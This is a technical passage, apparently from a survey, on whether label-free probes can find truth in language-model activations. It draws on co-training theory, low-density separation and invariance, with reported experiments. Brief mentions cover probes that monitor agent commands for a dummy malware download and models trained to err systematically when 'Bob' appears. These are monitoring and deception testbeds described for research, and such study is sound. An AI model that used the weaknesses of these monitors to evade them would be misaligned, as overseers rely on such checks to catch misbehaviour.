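Here each of the 20 components contains 5% of the data. After 60 random labels, 20 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of new cases remain undecided. With only two equal components, five labels would leave 3% undecided. A researcher who could choose which statements to label would need only 20 labels, one per component. If both views revealed a thousand topics, there would be 2,000 components, and it would take about 6,000 random labels to reduce the undecided share to 5%.

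Activations are an extreme case because a vector of several thousand precise numbers practically identifies the text that produced it. Each statement is therefore in its own component, as in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. Components merge only if the learner has to treat similar activations alike, as a linear probe must once it has enough examples.

### Weaker conditions than independence

Later theorists asked how much dependence co-training can tolerate. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, discuss a relaxation by Steven Abney called weak dependence. Take any set S₁ of values of the first view and any set S₂ of values of the second. Among the positive examples, weak dependence requires that

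Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α · Pr(S₂)

for some fixed α above zero. With α = 0.1, learning that the first view is about chemistry can make a second view about history ten times rarer, but it cannot make it impossible. In the ten-topic example it is impossible, so the condition fails for every α.

Balcan and colleagues propose a much weaker condition, called expansion. Let S₁ and S₂ now be the sets on which the two classifiers are already confident that an example is positive. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets,

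Pr(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are), Pr(neither is)]

Suppose both classifiers are confident about 20% of the true statements and neither is confident about 70%. They can learn from each other only on the remaining 10%, where exactly one is confident, so training would stall if there were no such statements. This pair of sets meets the condition for ε up to 0.5.

One of their examples shows how much dependence this allows. The data fall into many clusters in each view, and each cluster in the first view occurs with only three in the second. This violates weak dependence, since most combinations never occur. But if the links between clusters form a well-connected network, with no group cut off from the rest, one labelled example can still spread its label through the entire class. In the ten-topic example, the true chemistry statements are cut off, because both classifiers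 can be confident about all of them while neither is confident about anything else. Statements that look like chemistry in one view and biology in the other would connect the two topics. With enough such statements, expansion could hold for truth even though independence doesn't.

The theorem also assumes that the initial confident sets contain only positive examples and that neither learner is ever confident and wrong. It needs both assumptions because when a learner is confident about an example in one view, the procedure uses that label in the other view without checking it. If the starting set contained a false statement, the procedure could go on to label other false statements as true, in the same way that it extends the label from one true statement to others.

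Balcan and colleagues simulated data in which some links connect clusters of opposite classes. They used 5,000 clusters of each class in each view and let 10%, 1% or 0.1% of links go to the wrong class. In each case, the confident set quickly grew to cover the true class, but after a delay it also spread through the false class, so overall accuracy rose and then fell. According to their analysis, accuracy with balanced classes peaks when the share of positives covered and the share of negatives covered sum to one. The procedure has then called exactly half of all examples positive, so a researcher who knew that the classes were balanced could stop at about the right time without labels.

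In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) extended the theory beyond pairs of views. They give each text a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases, and ask whether texts with wrong starting labels have enough neighbours with correct ones. Expansion has to hold only for the sets that the chosen family of classifiers can produce, so it can be estimated from a finite labelled sample. Their theorem includes Blum and Mitchell's setting as a special case.

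Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews. A crude rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. Among the reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones. They then trained a linear classifier on these labels, using vectors from a text-embedding model called SentenceBERT. Its worst error over five runs was 4% on negative reviews and 35% on positive ones. The estimated expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews, where the classifier corrected the rule, and 0.50 for positive reviews, where it did not. These estimates may be too high, because finding the worst-expanding set is computationally intractable and they searched for it with a random heuristic. Still, the same procedure could work for truth, given labelled statements and a paraphrasing model.

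### Candidate views of a statement

Blum and Mitchell could argue for independence because different people wrote the page and the link to it. The obvious candidate views of a statement, however, all come from processing the same claim. Two such views are independent given its truth only if they share no other information about the claim.

**Negation.** CCS in effect treats the two texts in a contrast pair as views. It requires them to have opposite labels, which becomes a requirement that they agree once the labels on one side are reversed. The texts share the entire question, including its topic, length, difficulty and emotional tone, so they are close to the unhelpful case in which one view copies the other.

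**Paraphrases** can differ in vocabulary and length, which removes some of the shared surface features. But they make the same claim, so the topic, the tone and whether most people believe the claim stay the same.

**Layers.** A model's layers make poor views of a statement. The model computes each layer from the one before, so a full record of one layer determines the next. Early layers may also contain too little about truth to determine the label. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates a general truth direction from a polarity direction, which classifies plain statements correctly but gets negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction only about 10%. The general direction is the stronger of the two by the middle layers, but on simple factual tasks the probes from late layers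 resemble one another, so those layers repeat each other.

Two models from different companies are the nearest equivalent of two authors. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) shows that a similar pairing can be useful in practice. It uses a prompted model as one view of a text and a second model's representation of the text as the other. But companies train their models on much the same internet text, so the models can share the same human misconceptions.

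The best evidence on this comes from models' answers, not their activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. This is a problem for using several models as views, because the models most likely to know things that people cannot check are also the ones whose errors coincide most.

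Two models that both favour the first option when unsure will often make the same mistake even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, so random choice is not quite the right comparison. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling wrong answers between questions, which preserves how often each model chooses each wrong option. It finds signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share confident errors on difficult science questions. The sample was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions, was not statistically significant.

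*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how correlated errors limit majority voting in practice. When models failed a question in its benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, if 15 voters were each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

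Some recent work on combining models' judgements drops the assumption of independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that models used as judges share training data and model families, so the classical formulas need not apply to them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows the models' errors to depend on one another in any way. Without independence, the models' answers are compatible with a range of possibilities about the truth.

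### What the two members of a contrast pair share

Contrast pairs allow a more direct look inside the activations. For a direction w, let a be the score of the centred "Yes" activation along w, and b the score of the centred "No" activation. The principal-component method looks for the direction along which a − b varies most. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, analysed this method while developing an extension of it called VINC-S, starting from a standard identity:

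Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The first two terms reward any direction along which activations vary a lot. The covariance term rewards directions along which one score tends to fall as the other rises, as should happen for truth. The method therefore implicitly favors consistency under negation.

The terms can also conflict. Along a perfect truth direction, a might be 1 when b is −1, and −1 when b is 1, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If a and b are unrelated along some other direction and each has a variance of 3, the total is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6, and the method ranks that direction higher. A topic feature that has the same value in both texts contributes nothing, however large its variance. For example, a variance of 25 gives 25 + 25 − 50 = 0.

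In its difference form, Schouten and Bloem's method amounts to keeping only the covariance term. On Llama-2-7b activations at the full stop that ends each text, the covariance term alone scored 99% on statements about cities, 93% on Amazon reviews and 93% on comparisons, while the principal-component method scored 51%, 53% and 56%.

EleutherAI found nearly the opposite on a harder test. It used models that answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". It trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. Averaged over all layers, the probes did best with the variance terms and no covariance term, reaching an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 when variance and covariance had equal weight. EleutherAI called all the effects small and noted that the models' additional training had not covered the token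 position where it read the activations. The two results are compatible because Schouten and Bloem tested on more examples from the same dataset, whereas EleutherAI tested whether a probe still works when the context changes. Movement in opposite directions across a pair can be a good sign of truth in one setting without identifying a feature that carries over to the other.

Covariance also provides a check on independence. Suppose the two activations were independent given the right answer. They could then covary only because their averages differ between questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. If q is the share of questions with the answer yes, the covariance along w would be

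Cov(a, b) = q(1 − q) · (w · δ⁺)(w · δ⁻)

where δ⁺ is the average "Yes" activation on questions with the answer yes minus its average on the others, and δ⁻ is the same difference for the "No" activations. Any direction perpendicular to both δ⁺ and δ⁻ would have zero covariance.

Schouten and Bloem's method scores each of its perpendicular directions with an eigenvalue, which is proportional to −Cov(a, b) along that direction. If the two members of a pair were independent given the truth, at most one eigenvalue could be positive, apart from sampling noise. Several large positive eigenvalues would therefore show, without any labels, that the members of a pair share more than the answer.

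CCS is more reliable where one eigenvalue dominates, as on Amazon reviews, than where the spectrum of eigenvalues is spread out, as on SNLI. On COPA, two eigenvalues stand out. The table gives the average accuracy of CCS on Llama-2-7b over 30 random starting points, with the standard deviation where it is at least one point.

| Dataset | At the answer (%) | At the full stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 91 |
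| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 93 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

A single dominant eigenvalue does not establish independence, because a list of the ten largest eigenvalues leaves out the negative ones. Features with the same value in both texts, such as topic, produce positive covariance and therefore negative eigenvalues.

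The dominant feature also need not be truth. On COPA, the top direction tracked sentiment. In one question, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the task is to choose what happened next. The answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 along this direction, and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. Both scores were close to zero when neither answer was much gloomier than the other, as in a question about a burglary where the answers were that the owners were asleep or that the alarm went off.

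If which answer is right and which is gloomier can both be determined from either member of a pair alone, the graph for COPA has at least four connected components, one for each combination. That allows 16 labellings, including truth, sentiment and the reverse of each. Agreement between the two members doesn't favour truth over the other labellings. RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another, may have a similar problem. The first principal component of the differences predicted its answers with 49% accuracy and the second with 68%, although choosing the best of several components after seeing the results exaggerates how well it predicts.

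### How to measure dependence given truth

No published study appears to have directly measured how dependent two sets of activations are once the truth of the statement is known. In their closing remarks, Dasgupta and colleagues identified the mutual information between the views given the label as the natural measure. This is how much information one view provides about the other when the label is already known. They suggested that future theorems might allow a small amount of it. In the ten-topic example, the shared topic alone contributes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

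*Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution* (2019) gives a version for any number of views. It adds up the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of each view given the label, subtracts the entropy of all the views together given the label, and divides by the number of views. The result is zero only if the views are independent given the label.

Entropies are hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, but a simpler test would avoid them. A researcher would take labelled statements on many topics and record two views of each, such as activations from two different models. Using only the true statements, the researcher would then pair each first view with the second view of a different statement. This shuffling preserves the label and the distribution of each view but removes every other connection between them. The researcher would train a classifier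 to tell real pairs from shuffled ones and test it on new statements. Accuracy reliably above 50% would show that the views are dependent given that a statement is true. The researcher would then repeat the test on the false statements.

Full activations would almost certainly fail this test, since a classifier could match topics. A researcher could learn more by repeating the shuffling within each topic, and then within groups that also match in sentiment or popularity. If the classifier did no better than chance once the groups were fine enough, those groups would give an estimate of what the views share. The researcher could then use the component formula to calculate a number of labels from the number of groups.

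To test whether two trained probes are independent given a statement's truth, it is enough to count how often both are wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. If both are instead wrong on 12%, they agree on 84% of statements, and the earlier formula, which assumes independence, gives an accuracy of 91% when the real figure is 80%. Counting joint errors requires labels, so researchers can make this correction only on statements whose truth someone can check.

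## Is there a sparse region between true and false statements?

Co-training needs two descriptions of every statement, but a learner with only one can still use how the data are distributed. If true statements cluster in one region of the activation space and false ones in another, with few in between, the learner can look for the gap and put its boundary there. The assumption that such a gap separates the classes is called the low-density assumption, or the cluster assumption.

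Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, give a precise version due to Philippe Rigollet. It keeps only the points x where the density of the data, p(x), is greater than a chosen level a. These points form separate connected pieces, and Rigollet assumes that all points in a piece have the same best label. With k pieces there are 2ᵏ possible labellings, however many statements there are. Two pieces leave four labellings, the same number that independent views leave.

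Ben-David and colleagues also limit how many labels unlabelled data can save. A learner that ignores unlabelled data needs at most d times as many labels as one that uses it, where d is the number of dimensions. For activations with 4,096 entries, the saving could still be very large.

### Known clusters, unknown names

Castelli and Cover (1995) analysed the most favourable case in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples*. Each class has its own distribution, and the learner has enough unlabelled examples to recover both distributions exactly and only needs to learn which distribution belongs to which class.

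With no labels at all, the error is 1/2. With one label, it falls to 2R\*(1 − R\*), where R\* is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve. After l labels, the error exceeds R\* by roughly e^(−αl), where

α = −log(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx)

Here η is the share of the data in the first class, and f₁ and f₂ are the two densities.

Suppose the classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are two standard deviations apart. The best threshold lies halfway between the means and misclassifies 15.9% of examples. With only one label, the error is higher, at 2 × 0.159 × 0.841 = 26.7%, because the labelled example has a 15.9% chance of lying on the wrong side of the threshold, which would make the learner swap the two classes. After five labels, the error is 16.7%.

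All this assumes that the clusters match the classes. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied a learner that finds clusters only approximating the classes, then names each cluster by a majority vote of its labelled examples. The number of labels needed depends on the correct class's lead over the other class in the cluster where that lead is smallest. If one cluster is 84% true and the other 84% false, the lead is 0.68. If the clusters follow topic and half the statements on each topic are true, the lead is zero, and no number of labels can give the clusters useful names. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* makes the more general point that most real data are unlikely to come from a mixture whose components a learner can identify.

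### When the best boundary is the densest point

Looking for the sparsest boundary can fail even when the clusters are the classes. In Ben-David and colleagues' first example, the classes are normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the calculation above. The best threshold is 1, but the combined data is densest there, so a learner that avoids dense regions would put its boundary somewhere else.

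In the second example from Ben-David and colleagues, the density dips between the two classes, but the lowest point of the dip is not the best threshold. One class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best threshold is about 1.7, while the sparsest point between the means is about 2.4. They give errors of 0.17 and 0.21 for these two thresholds. These figures appear to be the sum of the two classes' error rates; as a share of all the data, the errors are about 8.5% and 10.7%.

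In the third example, the error doubles. Where the classes overlap, the density of one falls in a straight line to zero while the density of the other rises almost as steeply. Their sum therefore keeps falling until the first density reaches zero, so the sparsest point is at the far edge of the overlap instead of near its middle.

If a learner has already discarded the accurate classifiers, more labels cannot make it accurate. Ben-David and colleagues prove this for Balcan and Blum's scheme, in which the learner keeps only classifiers that score well on compatibility. Unless the classifiers it keeps include a close approximation to every classifier in the original set, there is some true labelling on which the learner's error stays high however many labels it gets.

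They also conjectured that, without an assumption linking the labels to the shape of the data, even perfect knowledge of that shape reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) proves a larger reduction, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, when each classifier outputs the value of one of n binary features. If the learner has to consider every possible classifier, however, knowing the shape does not reduce the number of labels needed.

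### How accurate can a probe be without a gap?

The first counterexample is the borderline case of a general calculation. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means m and −m, and the two classes are equally common. The density of all the scores together is

f(x) = ½φ(x − m) + ½φ(x + m)

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. By symmetry, the curve is flat at the midpoint, x = 0, so the midpoint is either a peak or a dip. The second derivative decides which:

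f″(0) = (m² − 1) φ(m)

This is negative when m is less than 1, which makes the midpoint a peak. A dip appears only when m exceeds 1, so the means must be more than two standard deviations apart.

A threshold at zero correctly classifies a share Φ(m) of the statements, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. At m = 1, the accuracy is 84% and the AUROC, which is Φ(√2 · m), is 0.92. Truth could therefore be readable with 84% accuracy even if there is no sparse region between true and false statements. The dip in density between them is still shallow at accuracies well above 84%.

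| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Accuracy | AUROC | Density at midpoint, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.76 | 100% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 0.92 | 100% |
| 2.6 | 90% | 0.97 | 84% |
| 3.3 | 95% | 0.99 | 51% |
| 4.7 | 99% | 0.9995 | 13% |

Adding dimensions does not by itself create a gap. If the two classes have the same shape in activation space, we can rescale the axes so that both classes are round. The density then follows the curve above along the line joining the means, and is multiplied by the same normal curve in every other direction, so a gap still exists only if the best linear probe is more than 84% accurate.

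With many dimensions, the learner also has to choose a direction. Suppose the means of true and false statements are two standard deviations apart along one axis, and an unrelated feature splits the data into halves whose means are four standard deviations apart along another. The density of scores at the boundary is φ(1) = 0.24 for truth and φ(2) = 0.05 for the other feature. A learner looking for the sparsest boundary would choose the other feature.

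### The geometry of true and false statements

Burns argued that accurate statements tend to appear together, which is a good reason to expect models to separate true from false statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tests a version of this idea by training models on data in which true statements occur with true ones and false with false. The models first learned to look up facts. Their activations then came to separate true from false contexts linearly, and the models used this separation to adjust their confidence in the next prediction. However, the calculation above shows that a linear separator can exist without a gap between the two groups.

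Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, examined the geometry in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Assigning each answer to the class with the nearer average worked about as well as a trained probe. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one reduced performance by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. They conclude that each class is a single cluster and that the classes differ mainly in their means, not in their shapes. The two-normals model is therefore a reasonable approximation here, though these tests do not show that the scores are exactly normal.

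In the original activations, the difference between the class averages gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the two-normals model, these values correspond to means 0.8 to 1.9 standard deviations apart, too close for the density to dip between them. Supervised probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. At 0.97 the density would dip between the means, but only to about 80% of its peak. A learner without labels would also have to find the direction with this dip. On the four models for which Cho and colleagues report CCS, it reached only 0.54 to 0.85, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for supervised probes.

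Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for clusters more directly in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. True and false statements did not form distinct clusters in the three leading directions. The distance between the two centres was only about half the spread of the data for statements from TruthfulQA, CounterFact (a set of often obscure facts) and a mixture of the two. Yet a single direction separated true from false CounterFact statements with an AUROC of 0.79.

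The same method reached 0.94 on 45 pairs of very common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. That corresponds to means about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and the density dips only about 2% between them. There may be a real gap on still easier material. Schouten and Bloem report 99% accuracy on statements about cities, which would put the density at the midpoint at around 13% of the peak, although their method also uses contrast pairs.

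Vicidomini attributes the differences to which facts the model has learned. Three Qwen models of increasing size correctly completed 28%, 32% and 38% of a sample of CounterFact prompts, and their AUROCs on CounterFact were 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83. Other factors clearly matter too. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions correctly completed slightly fewer prompts than the base model (34% compared with 36%) but had a much higher AUROC (0.88 compared with 0.78).

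If Vicidomini is broadly right, the low-density assumption is most plausible for facts that a model has learned well. These may include facts that people cannot check, so the assumption could still hold where label-free methods would be most useful. But a researcher who cannot check the answers will have trouble telling whether the model has learned them.

The gap can also change with the prompt. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that adding context generally moves true and false statements further apart. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the three leading components of Chinchilla 70B's activations for TruthfulQA. They saw no clusters of right and wrong answers with an ordinary prompt, but faint clusters appeared when they used the instruction, mentioned earlier, to interpret questions literally.

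### Can contrast pairs open a gap?

These results are for single statements, but the principal-component method uses the difference between the two members of a contrast pair. Subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, so there can be a gap in the differences even when there is none in the single statements.

Suppose the classes are D standard deviations apart for single texts, and the variation unrelated to truth has a correlation of ρ between the two members of a pair. After subtraction, the two groups of questions are

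D · √(2/(1 − ρ))

standard deviations apart. Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to D = 1.15. If ρ is 0.75, the distance grows to 3.25. The accuracy rises from 72% to about 95%, and the density at the midpoint falls to roughly half the peak. Any correlation above about 0.34 would be enough to produce some dip.

This makes low-density separation much more plausible for contrast pairs than for single statements. But subtraction also widens the gap for every other feature that flips between the two statements in a pair. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, for example, the most visible clusters sometimes corresponded to the opinion of a character in the prompt.

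### Does CCS look for a gap?

The confidence term in CCS penalises probabilities near 0.5, which belong to activations near the boundary. This has a similar purpose to measuring density, which CCS does not do. The table gives the results of Schouten and Bloem's loss-term experiment, described earlier, for each dataset, along with the accuracy of the first principal component of the differences.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only | First component |
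|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 98% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 94% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 87% |

The confidence term does more than rule out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem ruled out that probe in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector θ and by removing directions in which the training data do not vary. The consistency term still averaged only 58% to 74%. This result fits their explanation that the confidence term favours directions of high variance.

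Scores along a direction can have high variance without having a gap. Suppose one direction gives every activation a score of exactly 1 or −1, which leaves a gap, while another gives scores that follow a single normal curve with a standard deviation of 5. If the members of each pair have opposite scores in both cases, the average confidence term is 0.072 for the direction with the gap and about 0.030 for the one without. Minimizing the term therefore selects the direction without a gap, because most of its scores are farther from zero.

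The ranking of the two directions changes if θ can grow. Doubling θ's length makes their confidence terms roughly equal, and tripling it gives 0.002 for the direction with a gap and 0.010 for the direction with a single curve. The confidence term therefore rewards a gap only when θ is long enough, and otherwise mainly rewards spread.

The experiment is a limited test because the first principal component already classified statements about as well as full CCS on all five datasets, as the last column of the table shows. A term that favours high variance would therefore almost certainly find truth. The table uses activations at the answer token. At the full stop that follows, the first component did little better than chance on three of these datasets. Truth was in the second component for cities (97% accuracy) and Amazon reviews (92%), and in the fourth for comparisons (94%). Full CCS still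 did well on all three, so it does not simply follow the largest source of variance.

This also qualifies Farquhar and colleagues' argument that the consistency condition does little, which they base on how often CCS and the principal-component method agree. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of questions, which is 68% if both are 80% accurate. CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than the formula predicts in every case Farquhar and colleagues tested. They also cite Scott Emmons's calculation that the principal-component method was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

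However, some of the agreement could arise because the same questions are hard for both methods. Suppose two unrelated methods both get the easy half of the questions right and guess on the rest. Each is then 75% accurate, and they agree on 75% of questions, whereas the formula predicts 62.5%. CCS and the principal-component method also disagree in some cases. At the full stop on the cities dataset, their accuracies were 99% and 51% respectively, so they agreed on at most 52% of statements.

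### What if the classes are unbalanced?

The calculations so far assume equal numbers of true and false statements. If the numbers are uneven, the means must be much farther apart before a gap appears. When one class makes up only 1% of the data, its scores do not form a second peak until the means are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a threshold halfway between the means would classify 98% of each class correctly.

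Centring makes the problem worse for contrast pairs. In the earlier toy case, where truth adds 1 or −1 to each activation and the answer is yes for a share q of the questions, truth contributes a variance of 16q(1 − q) to the differences. This is 4 when q is 0.5, but only 0.16 when q is 0.99. In the second case, an unrelated feature that flips within pairs could outrank truth with just over 4% of the variance that truth has in a balanced dataset.

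This matters in practice because many of the uses researchers have in mind involve rare failures. Canavan and colleagues tested one such use, detecting malicious commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent had issued on a computer, either just to complete a task or also to download and run a dummy malware file. They trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and measured how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

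With 99% or 100% safe examples, only easy-to-hard generalisation had an AUROC above 0.75. Its probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the balance of the command sequences could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Even the better scores may partly reflect who wrote the commands rather than whether they were malicious, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

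In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, the label-free probes did worse only when the training set had no incorrect solutions. So the effect of imbalance depends on which class is missing, which a researcher without labels will not know in advance.

Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, to estimate the labels and resample the data into a more balanced set. This could work if the weak classifier is accurate enough, but they warn that salient features and unanswerable questions could interfere. Balancing the dataset by hand, as benchmark designers usually do, requires knowing the answers.

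### Questions without an answer

Low-density separation also assumes that few statements belong between true and false. But a model may be unsure of a claim, and some claims are not objectively true or false. A good probe should give such claims intermediate scores, which puts them in the region the assumption requires to be nearly empty.

The confidence term penalizes scores near 0.5. A pair with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. If half the dataset consists of unanswerable claims, a probe that assigns probabilities of 1 and 0 to the answerable pairs and 0.5 and 0.5 to the rest has an average loss of 0.125. A probe that classifies every answerable claim as true and every unanswerable one as false can get close to zero.

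Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political value claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be recognised as part of personal liberty. They measured whether each method was more confident about mathematics than about politics. If G is the set of scores for mathematics, P the set for politics and X an equal mixture of the two, their measure is

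relative confidence = ½Var(G)/Var(X)

where Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)², and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and all political claims 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. If the probe gives one score to all mathematics and another to all politics, it is 0%.

On Llama 3.1 70B, every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two sets of scores have the same average, this means that the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. High accuracy on answerable questions therefore did not indicate that a method would recognise unanswerable ones.

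The methods failed in different ways. Repeatedly prompting the model with its own earlier answers ranked the mathematics solutions well but gave overconfident scores to the political claims. CCS separated the examples by dataset, which is the split with the lower loss in the calculation above. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between arithmetic and politics is unrealistically stark and caused some methods to make this split. A supervised probe did well on both parts of the test, but its training used the correct answers to the mathematics problems and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. It therefore needed labels showing which claims have an answer as well as which are true.

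## Does any invariance pick out truth and nothing else?

Rewording a statement does not change whether it is true. A probe for truth should therefore give the same output for "Cats are mammals" and "Every cat is a mammal", and a learner can use this requirement without labels. A classifier f is invariant under a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every text x. Researchers in computer vision use the same idea when they crop or recolour a photograph and require the classifier's output to stay the same.

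The kind of graph used earlier for co-training shows how much this helps. Here, a line connects each text to its rewordings, and connected texts must have the same label. With 1,000 claims in five wordings each, the 5,000 texts have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. The requirement reduces these to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because the five wordings of each claim form one component. But no line connects different claims, so a learner with no other restrictions still needs a label for each claim.

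A transformation could connect unrelated claims if it turned one claim into another with the same truth value, such as "Cats are mammals" into "Paris is in France". But whoever writes the transformation has to know that the two claims are both true or both false. Joining 1,000 claims into a single component takes 999 such facts, and one label then determines the truth value of every claim. Together, the 999 facts and the label contain as much information as labelling every claim directly.

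### What invariance recovers

The most relevant theorem comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the hidden factors behind each example into content c, which the transformations never change, and style s, which they may change. An example is x = f(c, s) and its transformed version is x̃ = f(c, s̃), where f is smooth and invertible. The learner sees only x and x̃. It looks for a smooth function g, with one output between 0 and 1 for each dimension of content, that minimises

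E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises any difference between the outputs for an example and its transformed version. A function that gave every example the same output would incur no penalty, so the second term rewards entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the available range.

The theorem requires that practically every combination of factors can occur and that every style factor has some chance of changing. Any g that minimises the expression then satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. g cannot depend on style, because its outputs for x and x̃ would then sometimes differ. It cannot discard any content either, because von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a smooth function of content can reach the highest entropy only if it is invertible. They prove this for continuous factors, whereas truth is usually binary, but they expect the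 result to hold more broadly.

The learner therefore recovers everything that the transformations leave unchanged, in some unknown mixture. If the content consists of truth and popularity, h might return their sum and their difference, and then neither output is truth. A truth probe has only one output, so it cannot hold all the content, and invariance does not determine which part it keeps. If the transformations leave four yes-or-no properties unchanged, those properties have 16 combinations, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 labellings depend only on them, and all of these labellings are invariant.

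An experiment with computer-generated images shows the same thing in practice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks to give similar outputs to two altered versions of an image, then tested how well they could predict different factors from the outputs, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Object class scored 0.42 when they only distorted colours and 0.14 when they only took small crops. With both alterations, class scored 1.00, but the position of the spotlight also scored 0.93. The researchers could tell which combination preserved class only because they already knew the class of every object.

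Even when a style factor is changed, the learned representation can still predict it if style depends on content. In their simulations, the representation explained only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when style depended on content. Similarly, if popular claims tend to use simpler words, a probe that is perfectly invariant to wording can still predict much of the wording from popularity.

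### What a paraphrase preserves

The misconception that people use only ten percent of their brains can be reworded as "Nine-tenths of the human brain goes unused". The new sentence is just as false, but it is also still about the brain, slightly discouraging and widely believed. A faithful paraphrase of a claim about taxes or immigration would normally preserve its political leaning too.

Adding the requirement that negation reverses the answer eliminates some of these properties as direct rivals to truth, but not all of them.

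| Property of a claim | Does a paraphrase preserve it? | Does negation reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Yes |
| Topic | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | Mostly | Often |
| Political leaning | Mostly | Often |
| Whether most people believe it | Yes | Yes, if most people have a view |
| Length and vocabulary | No | No |

Topic can become a candidate again when combined with the final word of a contrast pair by exclusive-or, as described earlier. Popular belief is a candidate without being combined with anything, because it behaves just as truth does under both transformations.

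### The VINC-S objective

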